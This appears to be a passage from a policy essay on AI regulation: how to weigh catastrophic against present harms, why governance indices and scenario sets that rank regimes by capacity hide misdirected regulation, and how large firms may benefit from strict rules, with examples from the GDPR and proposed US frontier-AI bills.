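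These figures leave out inspectors' hours, budgets and fines, which are better evidence of a regime's aim than the number of laws. They still cast doubt on the claim that American lawmakers have neglected present harms because they fear catastrophe. But they cannot show that catastrophic risk gets too little attention, because two laws covering the largest developers might do more than a hundred narrow ones.

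### Disagreements about probability, values and what regulation can achieve

Suppose a government has 100 inspectors and must assign them either to biased hiring software or to models that could help someone start a pandemic. All the numbers here are invented. Biased software wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants a year, and the inspectors could prevent a tenth of those rejections, or 20,000. The pandemic would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The inspectors could reduce that chance by a tenth, so on average they would save

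10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,000 lives a year.

To compare the two, the government has to decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death. If it chooses 100, the work on pandemics is worth 100,000 rejections and is five times as valuable as the work on hiring. Changing any one of three numbers reverses the result:

- If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100,000, the work on it is worth only 1,000 rejections.
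- If a death counts as much as 10 rejections, it is worth 10,000.
- If inspectors can reduce the chance of a pandemic by only 1%, it is also worth 10,000.

The first change is about probability, and evidence can in principle narrow disagreement about it, though the range of views is still very wide. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%, while Barnett and Scher treat extinction as the likely result of the present course. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near, so she would probably reject the question. Experts also disagree about who is making the mistake. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent thought the biggest risk was people ruling catastrophe out, and another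 thought "evil corporations" a more pressing risk than evil AI.

The second change is about values, which no experiment can settle. The arithmetic also works only if harms to different people can be added up. Someone might reject that assumption because discrimination violates a person's rights, or because the people it harms already have less than others. DAIR wants technology to answer to marginalised communities, so in its view it matters who suffers a harm as well as how many do. Andreessen would also count the growth lost under each set of rules, and other people would count the interests of future generations, which would make extinction far worse than its death toll alone suggests.

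The third change is about what regulation can achieve, and people who agree on everything else can still disagree about it. Barnett and Scher want governments to enforce a halt through controls on specialised chips. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous models are in circulation. A person could accept MIRI's estimate of the danger and still prefer such defences because a worldwide halt seemed unachievable. These disagreements are worth separating from the others because a government can test some of them by trying a rule and measuring what happens.

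### Failures on every standard

Some regulations fail no matter which risks one puts first. If a certificate for hiring software does not reduce bias, it neither helps the people DAIR wants to protect nor reduces the risk of extinction, and Andreessen would object to its cost. A privacy law also fails on all these views if it lets companies set the level of protection so low that it hides nothing.

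Misdirection can therefore be standard-relative or standard-independent. It is standard-relative when a regime reduces the harms it targets but neglects others that some people consider more important. An example is an AI law that regulates hiring software strictly and effectively but does not address biological weapons. Misdirection is standard-independent when most of a regime's effort goes into rules that reduce neither the harm they target nor any other, and that bring no other benefit large enough to justify them. The last condition is necessary because rules can have benefits that nobody intended.

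A regime can also do some good and still fail by every camp's standard. Suppose an authority replaced its several-hundred-page certificates with a short test of the software itself, found more bias that way, and reassigned the freed-up inspectors to dangerous models. The risks from bias and from dangerous models would both fall, and companies would have less paperwork. Every camp would have reason to prefer the new arrangement and can therefore say that the old one wasted effort.

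People with different priorities can agree on what evidence is needed to show that a rule has failed in this way. For example, researchers could send a hiring system matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, before and after the rule takes effect. If the gap in rejections stays the same, the rule has probably not worked, regardless of whether discrimination matters more than pandemics.

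It is harder to say how common such failures are. Hung and colleagues found that, for every risk they studied, fewer than half of the documents mentioning it set out detailed measures. They suggest that some of this may be symbolic governance, in which officials acknowledge a risk without creating enforceable terms. They also note that a short text may be deliberately flexible, and that readers cannot tell from length alone whether it is flexible or symbolic.

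### Stating the standard in a scenario

Elected legislators have the authority to choose a country's priorities, and governments change them, as they have with the mandates of their AI safety institutes. Scenario writers lack that authority, but they must choose a standard to call an imagined regime misdirected. They should therefore state that standard, including whose harms count, over what period, how likely the main dangers are, and what regulators could do about them.

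A writer might say that the imaginary authority with 900 staff is misdirected because most of its work does not reduce the chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 1,000 people before 2040. A reader who cares more about discrimination can then judge the authority by that standard instead. If its certificates for hiring software make hiring fairer, the reader may decide that the authority is well aimed, and the disagreement with the writer is about priorities. If the certificates don't make hiring fairer, both will call the authority misdirected. Changing how much weight each risk gets would also change a country's score on any index that combines several risks into one number.

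## Why a single scale from weak to strong governance hides these futures

A scale from weak to strong governance ranks countries, or imagined futures, by capacity alone. The authority with 900 staff would rank near the top, and its score would not show that it has no legal grounds to inspect the dangerous model. How much this matters depends on whether scenario writers and governance indices actually use such a scale. Scenario writers mostly leave governance out or treat it as a good thing of which there is too little, which is slightly different. Governance indices come closer to a true single scale.

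### Governance in four scenario sets

None of the six axes in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* is about governance. This is partly deliberate, because the scenarios exclude any intervention by the UK government so that departments can add and test their own policies. The exclusion is sensible, since a scenario that already included a British AI regulator would be hard to use when deciding whether to create one. But it covers only British policy, so foreign and international rules can still differ between scenarios.

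The rules in these scenarios differ mostly in how many countries agree to them and obey them. The axis for global cooperation runs from fragmentation and conflict to agreement on shared AI governance standards, which is the favourable end. In "Augmented Growth", allied countries adopt common safety standards for the most capable systems, and the standards generally work, although some countries may be cheating. In "Open Frontier", Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. Neither scenario describes a world in which everyone obeys rules that check the wrong thing.

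"Slow Burn" comes closer. In that future, people use AI widely but give it little access or autonomy, partly for legal reasons, and the economy gains little. The narrative mentions legal liability but doesn't explain what harm the law prevents. The law could be a sound liability rule that deters reckless use, or one so broad that hospitals avoid a good diagnostic tool. Both would fit the scenario's score of 1 for adoption, though a government would want to keep the first and repeal the second.

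The guidance on using the scenarios does include a failed check, but only as an example of a shock that planners might add. Government and leading laboratories agree on checks for AI systems, which then fail because nobody can evaluate "general intelligence" across all its applications. The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It redefined the security axis as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness. A regime can then succeed at one and fail at the other, although lost competitiveness is only one of the harms of a badly aimed rule.

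The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* builds five scenarios from two main variables, the pace of progress and how far a single actor dominates development. Each scenario has two endings. Governance is not one of the main variables, but it appears in the stories. In one ending of "Plateau", where AI runs into technical limits, doctors adopt AI for diagnosis "in regions where it's legal". This implies that it is illegal in other regions, but the story does not cover the patients there.

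In the other ending of "Plateau", a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The ban comes late, because copies of the model are already online. It may also be badly aimed, because developers in the scenario have learned to compress leading models into much smaller ones with little loss of performance. The scenario moves on to cyber defence without exploring that possibility.

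Barnett and Scher define their four scenarios largely by what governments do. They rate each scenario on four risks, including "lock-in," in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Jointly build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
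| US National Project | The United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Mostly leave AI companies alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Threaten to disrupt rivals' AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings contradict the simple rule that a stronger state is safer. The US National Project does better than Light-Touch on misuse, because a government that guards its models closely can keep them from terrorists. But it does no better on loss of control, and it does worse on war and lock-in. Much of the danger comes from the project's purpose of reaching superintelligence before anyone else. Barnett and Scher prefer a halt, but they also concede that governments could abuse the machinery of a halt for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce that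 risk.

No separate scenario covers a government that regulates private AI companies strictly but for other reasons. Such a country would presumably count as Light-Touch, even if its companies employed thousands of compliance staff, because frontier development would carry on much as it does now.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes closest to treating what governance aims at as an axis. Its two-by-two matrix sorts futures by whether the global governance system prioritises "safety and responsibility", "inclusion and access", both or neither. In two "suboptimal" scenarios, the system pursues one goal at the expense of the other. For example, strict safety rules might leave poorer countries without useful AI. Anyone who thought access mattered more would call that regime misdirected, however well it enforced its rules.

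The exception is only partial, because the matrix does not separate prioritizing a goal from achieving it. In the worst case the system achieves neither goal, and in the ideal case it achieves both. The matrix has no box for a system that puts safety first and spends heavily on it without making anyone safer. A single axis for safety also hides the choice of which risks to address.

Four sets are too few to show what scenario writers do in general, and these were written for other purposes. They mostly do neglect strong but misdirected governance, though they rarely place governance on a scale from weak to strong. More often, governance in them fails because it is absent, late or disobeyed, or, in the US National Project, because it joins the race. A planner who rehearsed with these sets would get little practice at spotting a regime that is active and obeyed but aimed at the wrong risks.

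### What governance indices count

In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) score 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition, on 43 indicators in four broad groups. Their evidence includes policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risk. They want the index to depict "national AI governance capacity" and to help governments recognise their "maturation stages". The phrase "maturation stages" suggests that every country develops along a single path, with some further ahead than others.

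The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and publishes its scoring rules in detail. It has 38 indicators, one of which is a penalty. The other 37 fall into five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, government policy makes up 60% of the score, the involvement of civil society organisations 10% and background conditions 30%. These conditions include the rule of law, the price of phones and other devices, and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources.

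The policy score covers 17 topics, each worth up to 22 points before conversion to a common scale. Up to 16 of those points come from official documents, which the index calls frameworks. Up to 12 of the 16 depend on the kind of document, so a binding law earns far more than a draft. A law earns half a point if it provides for a body to implement it and another half if it provides for monitoring.

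The other six points are for government initiatives, with two points each for up to three initiatives. The size of an initiative makes no difference, so a series of workshops can earn as much as an independent oversight body. This matters because workshops are much more common. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that the measures used to implement frameworks included training courses or workshops in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28.

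Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether these measures achieve their objectives, or how AI systems affect people's rights and lives. Adams and colleagues also recognize that governments often fail to act on what they publish. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, they found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. But a government can implement a framework without achieving its objectives. The imaginary authority implements everything in its rulebook, so it would do well on this measure too.

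The index's stated standard is human rights, as set out in a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI and related agreements. Safety and security is one of its 17 topics, so a country could score well without any rule on models that help people make pathogens. Adams and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about surveillance, misinformation and violence. The total score cannot settle this disagreement, because strength on one topic makes up for weakness on another.

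The only deduction for harmful aims lowers a country's final score if researchers find credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or mass biometric surveillance. The score falls by 4% for one type of use, 7% for two, 9% for three, and 10% for four or more. The deduction applies to 35 countries.

A deduction capped at 10% cannot stop stronger performance elsewhere from offsetting these failures, although Adeleke and colleagues say it does. China receives the maximum penalty, which lowers its score from 48.4 to 43.6 and puts it in 42nd place. It would be 35th without the penalty if every other score stayed the same. The deduction also does not change the scores for individual dimensions, so China still leads the United States on trust and safety, 64.2 to 59.2. Adams and colleagues admit that a country engaged in serious violations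 "may still score relatively well" on other dimensions.

They also acknowledge that the evidence favours secretive governments. The penalised countries include Canada and the Netherlands, where journalists and campaigners are free to expose what officials do. The penalty also doesn't depend on how many people a system harmed. Most importantly here, it covers only a government's own use of AI, so a regulator that spent its whole budget on pointless certificates would not be penalised.

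*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, using a narrower design that avoids some of these problems. It separates coverage of serious risks from institutions' ability to carry out their commitments, and both of these from protection for affected people and from public benefit. It also ties each score to the provision that supports it, so a reader can check the judgement. Singapore, for example, can score highly for describing a practice in detail and differently on whether the practice is compulsory. This makes it much easier to see which risks a regime targets in its written policy. It doesn't show which risks the regime targets in enforcement, because the framework assesses what policy provides on paper and does not estimate enforcement success or outcomes.

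A country's score on these indices is decent evidence of what its government has published and set up, but it is misleading as a measure of how safe people are from AI.

### A worked example

A small model shows when ranking by capacity goes wrong. It is purely illustrative, and all the numbers are invented. The harm that remains after governance has done its work is

H = Σ w(1 − c·a) + k·c

where

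- w is the weight of a risk, meaning the harm it would do if nobody governed it
- c is the regime's capacity, from 0 to 1
- a is how well the regime's effort hits that risk, also from 0 to 1
- k is the side cost of governing at full capacity, such as delayed treatments and paperwork, in the same units as the harm.

The symbol Σ sums the first term over all the risks. If c and a are both 1 for a risk, the regime removes that risk completely. If either is 0, the regime has no effect on that risk.

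Suppose there are two risks, with weights of 20 and 80, and no side costs. Regime A has a capacity of 0.9, but it concentrates on the smaller risk, so a is 0.9 for that risk and 0.1 for the larger one. The remaining harm is

20 × (1 − 0.81) + 80 × (1 − 0.09) = 3.8 + 72.8 = 76.6.

Regime B has a capacity of only 0.4, but it concentrates on the larger risk, so its values of a are 0.1 and 0.9. It leaves

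20 × (1 − 0.04) + 80 × (1 − 0.36) = 19.2 + 51.2 = 70.4.

B leaves less harm with less than half the capacity. If the weights are swapped, A is far better.

| | Weights 20 and 80 | Weights 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime A (high capacity, aims at the first risk) | 76.6 | 33.4 |
| Regime B (low capacity, aims at the second risk) | 70.4 | 89.6 |

A capacity scale puts A first in both columns. Someone who thinks the first risk is larger would disagree with someone who thinks the second is larger about which regime to copy, and the scale would favor the first person's choice without any justification.

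In the first column, A would leave 74 even at full capacity, which is still worse than B. At its existing capacity, A would match B if it moved only about 12% of its effort from the smaller risk to the larger one.

The example also shows that a mistake about aim must be large to outweigh capacity. With the total weight fixed at 100, B beats A only if the second risk has a weight above 74. At equal weights, A leaves 55 and B leaves 80. A capable regime can therefore put most of its effort into the lesser risk and still do more good than a weak regime with better priorities, which supports using a single scale. The scale fails when the neglected risk is much larger than the others. In the dispute over extinction and present harms, each side believes this of the risk it puts first.

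Side costs allow something worse. Rearranging the formula gives

H = Σw − c(Σ w·a − k).

The term Σ w·a is the harm that the regime would prevent at full capacity. More capacity reduces total harm if this term is larger than k, the harm from side effects at full capacity, and increases it if the term is smaller. For regime A in the first column, Σ w·a is 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26. Suppose that k is 30. Total harm is then 100 with no governance, 101.6 with a capacity of 0.4, and 103.6 with a capacity of 0.9. Each inspector the government hires prevents some harm but slightly increases the total. With the same k, more capacity would reduce total harm under a regime with B's aim, for which Σ w·a is 74.

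The model simplifies real regimes. Side costs probably do not rise in a straight line with capacity, and they depend on which rules a regime enforces. A rule against one danger might also make another worse, which the model could represent only with a negative value of a. Nobody can measure a to one decimal place either. The model supports only the limited conclusion that capacity multiplies the effect of whatever a regime is doing, so the value of that capacity cannot be judged without knowing the regime's aim.

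### A test from public health

Nobody has good enough data on AI harms to check whether countries with high governance scores suffer fewer of them. Public health offers a rough substitute. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on epidemic preparedness. The United States ranked first. COVID-19 appeared within weeks, and the United States later reported more than a million deaths from it.

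Across countries as a whole, those that the index rated as better prepared in 2019 tended to report more COVID-19 deaths, when anyone relying on it would have expected fewer.

This is partly because well-prepared countries count their dead more accurately, with more tests, more laboratories and more complete death registers. They also tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. The index looks better in comparisons that adjust for under-reporting and age, although these depend on uncertain estimates of how many deaths went unrecorded.

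The index may have been a fair guide on average, even though it was badly wrong about the United States, which it ranked first. The pandemic therefore does not prove that capacity scores are worthless. The United States had laboratories and experts in the right field, but political leaders often failed to use them or contradicted the experts, so its failure is not a clean example of misdirected capacity. Unused capacity is a different fault, although a single score hides both.

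The same test will have the same problem when applied to AI. Countries that require companies to report AI incidents will record more of them, so good governance may look dangerous in the raw figures. A fair test would have to estimate unreported harm, which is likely to be harder for AI-enabled fraud or discrimination than for deaths.

### The case for a single scale

People still use a single scale partly because it is simple. A minister can remember one number and ask why it fell. It is also easier to agree on how capable a regulator is than on which risks it should target. Barnett and Scher and the Distributed AI Research Institute would not accept the same list of priority risks, but they could agree on whether a regulator has inspectors, a budget and the power to demand documents. A scale limited to such facts would not depend on any view of which risks matter most, as long as nobody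 claimed that it measured safety.

A more ambitious defence is that capacity and good aim usually go together. An agency that can test models is more likely to notice a dangerous one, and an agency with a right to see accident reports can learn where harm is occurring. If so, capacity is a fair guide to aim, and measuring aim separately would add little. The link would not have to be very strong. In the worked example, if regime A's capacity had led it merely to split its effort evenly between the two risks, it would have left 55 units of harm, far less than B.

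The weak point of this defence is that officials can notice a bad target without being able to change it. The imaginary authority's inspectors may know that their computing threshold misses the most dangerous model, but only parliament, which set the threshold, can move it. Capacity should improve aim most where officials have some freedom to choose their targets, and least where the law fixes the targets in detail. No study of AI regulators yet shows how strong the link between capacity and aim is in either case.

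The scale also becomes less informative as governance capacity grows. Adams and colleagues found 31 countries, nearly a quarter of their sample, with no adopted framework on any of their 17 policy topics. Most of those governments would probably gain from having a few competent officials, whatever those officials looked at first, because there is so little governance to misdirect and the drawbacks would be small. Two countries with large, well-funded regulators will both sit near the top of the scale, but most of the difference in how well they protect people may come from what those regulators have chosen, or been told, to look for.

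## Regulation that serves the companies it regulates

No one has a stronger motive than regulated companies to influence what a regulator looks for. The largest developers lend experts to the imaginary authority with 900 staff, and several smaller competitors have gone out of business because of its forms. These two facts suggest regulatory capture but don't prove it.

### What an accuser has to show

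The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few companies, so they will spend heavily to get it. It costs each customer little, so few customers fight it. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which by then had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

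On Stigler's account, it is tempting to infer capture from the result alone. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), under which an accuser has to show three things:

1. what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
2. that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
3. that the industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it

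The case against the hypothetical developers fails on the third point because nothing shows that they meant to burden smaller rivals. They may have lent experts because the authority asked for help, and the experts may have written long forms to be thorough. An email proposing extra pages to burden smaller rivals would show that intent.

The first point is also hard to establish for AI. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve. Between them, the experts named 14 different goals.

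Capture can make rules either weaker or stronger. Carpenter calls it corrosive capture when an industry gets rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed. This usually results in weak governance, which existing scenario sets already cover. Stigler's airlines are an example of entry-barrier capture, in which established companies benefit from strict rules that keep others out. This leads more directly to strong but misdirected governance, because the companies want the rules enforced.

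### How companies can steer a strong regime

**Agenda-setting** starts before any rule exists, when companies influence which problems and remedies legislators discuss. A company can do this by publishing a safety policy that legislators then use as a template. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. California's SB 53 partly fits that description, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and the leading ones already did. But publishing frameworks may simply be good practice.

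**Control of information** matters because regulators depend on companies to learn what the companies' systems can do. Companies can withhold awkward facts and suggest what to measure. One AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. A strict law built on that measure would be easy for regulators to enforce and for the companies that proposed it to satisfy.

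**Staff movement** gives companies access to the people who write and interpret rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered the company. He was trying to weaken a law, but strong laws create a different incentive, because complicated rules make the people who understand them more valuable. One think-tank expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Officials who expect such job offers have less reason to simplify their rules.

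Fixed compliance costs can make a rule profitable for a company that has to obey it. Suppose a large developer makes $500 million a year in profit and a small one makes $20 million. A new rule requires a certificate that costs each of them $30 million a year. The small developer would now lose $10 million a year, so it closes. If its customers switch to the large developer and bring it another $40 million a year in profit, the large developer gains $10 million a year after paying for the certificate. If they bring only $25 million, it loses $5 million a year and should oppose the rule.

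Compliance costs do less to keep new competitors out of frontier AI development. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry do not matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A company that can raise that much for training can presumably raise another $30 million for compliance. The costs are a much greater threat to companies that train small models or build products on other companies' models.

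Licensing can hold back even a well-funded challenger because it imposes delay as well as cost. A developer with an approved model can keep selling it while officials review the next one, but a newcomer has nothing to sell until its first approval. Whoever sets the approval criteria may also base them on how established companies already work, so a safe but unfamiliar design would take longer to approve.

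### How much of the evidence is about weak rules

Almost all the evidence on AI companies' influence concerns weaker rules. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy in 13, but only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought it impractical. Another thought that developers were not yet trying because they had not commercialised their products successfully. The leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year, so that reason no longer applies.

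Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They were more worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The articles date from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common arguments they recorded were that regulation stifles innovation,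 is red tape, and conflicts with the national interest.

All three of those are arguments for less regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the 249 instances do not measure how much capture there is, and news reports of lobbying do not prove that it changed a law.

The two studies therefore give little support to the idea that AI companies are using strict rules to keep out rivals, though they do not rule it out for the future. When Wei and colleagues did their interviews, neither the United States nor the EU was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, so established companies had no strict regime to exploit.

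Lobbying for weaker rules can also produce a strong but misdirected regime if only some of the rules are weakened. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry might get requirements moved from the developers of general-purpose models to the organisations that use them. Inspectors could then visit thousands of hospitals and banks to check how they use a model, while nobody examined the model itself. The developer would have lobbied only to reduce its own duties, but the country would have an active regulator checking the wrong things.

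### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can favour established companies even if most of its supporters are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops closed for the day. The Baptists made the laws respectable, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for them in public.

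R Street, an American think tank, applies this account to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that intense competition gives established developers a motive to seek protection. Leadership at the frontier has passed between five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

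A motive is only part of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, and R Street does not identify a rule that developers obtained in this way. R Street also favours private governance over public regulation, so the argument suits its position. Yandle's account can be applied to nearly any safety rule, because nearly all of them make money for somebody. Makers of smoke alarms, for example, benefit from fire codes whether or not the codes are good.

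The account fits AI policy in 2026 only loosely, because the advocates and the companies often want different rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a letter to the Senate with other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports. The groups asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

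A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, took the opposite approach on several of these points. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them. The department would need a federal court order to stop a dangerous model, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. Many safety advocates criticised it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

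The companies and the advocates may still help each other early on, by persuading Congress that it must pass something. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Once Congress has decided to act, the two groups compete over the details, and companies usually have more lawyers to work on them.

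### Large firms' gains from the GDPR

The best evidence that strict rules can help large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the companies that supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

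The 17% rise in concentration was measured with an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Ten equal companies score 0.1 and two score 0.5, so a 17% rise is noticeable but far smaller than a move from ten companies to two. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, although concentration remained higher in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most.

Fixed costs are only one possible explanation. Website operators can be liable for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so they may have chosen large, well-known suppliers as the safer option. Similarly, if hospitals were liable for the AI models they used, they might buy only from the largest developers, even if small ones had complied fully.

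The effect on new products may have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the launch of new ones. Using a model of the app market, it also estimates that consumers lost about a third of the long-run benefit they got from apps. The count of departures gives every app equal weight, however many users it had, and the estimate of consumers' losses leaves out any gain in privacy.

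The GDPR would still not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken it, so there is little reason to think they designed it to hurt smaller rivals, even though some of them gained from it.

A regime can therefore serve established companies without anyone having captured it, so scenario writers don't need to invent a conspiracy. Whether such a regime is also misdirected depends on what else it achieves. Some market concentration may have been acceptable if the GDPR greatly improved privacy, but the public got little in return if companies mostly responded with consent banners that few people read.

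### Who would gain from the bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would regulate frontier models much more strongly than the country does now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main control |
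|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block release |

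**MONITOR** most resembles Stigler's airline example, because nobody could release an advanced model without permission. A new frontier developer would probably suffer most from a slow review, since it would have no approved model to sell in the meantime. Small companies could avoid review if the law covers only the most capable models. They might even benefit if customers had to wait for the leaders' newest products.

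Recent experience suggests that the leaders can lose too. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The companies held back were two of the strongest in the industry, and competitors behind them gained time. (A president could also use approvals to reward one company and punish another.)

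The July version of FRONTIER was designed to put the heaviest burden on the largest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed organisation for continuous checks. Roughly five companies would fall in the top group, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026).

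Tiers like these protect competition by sparing small companies fixed costs, but they can leave a gap in safety because a small developer's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under that draft. The July bill closed this gap by dropping the revenue condition for the basic duties.

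The SAFE AI bill would have government staff do the testing, so a small developer might not have to hire an expensive verifier. Its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let the regulator make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs they use. The leader would stay ahead if every company had to grow at the same rate from its current position, but the others could catch up if they all faced the same ceiling. Officials would make that choice after the bill passed, and it could affect competition more than anything in the text.

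The present evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for showing that large developers have captured MONITOR. The companies asked for regulation, but the leaked Anthropic draft was considerably more lenient than MONITOR, and no public evidence shows that a developer sought a prior-approval requirement to block its rivals. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, although Anthropic's draft would have. If MONITOR passes, capture is more likely to happen when officials write the approval criteria. Warning signs would include much longer waits for new companies than for established ones, or criteria that match one developer's internal procedures.

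### Sincere support and self-interested accusations

A company may support a rule because the rule is right. Suppose two developers would both like to spend three more months testing each model, but neither will wait alone because it fears the other will release first and take its customers. A law that makes both wait gives them what they wanted and makes the public safer, so their lobbying for it is no evidence of capture. One policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety.

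Public support is weak evidence of sincerity, though, because it commits a company to little. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Support is more convincing when a company keeps backing a rule after an amendment makes the rule costlier for that company than for its rivals.

Accusations of capture can be just as self-interested. A company that wants no regulation can call any proposed rule a plot by its larger competitors and present its own lobbying as a defence of small business. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, citing statements by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm among others.

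The leaked Anthropic draft drew both kinds of criticism. Safety advocates said it would make dangerous models harder to stop. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, because it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Both criticisms could be right, since a law can demand too little of the largest developers and still cost small ones more than they can afford.

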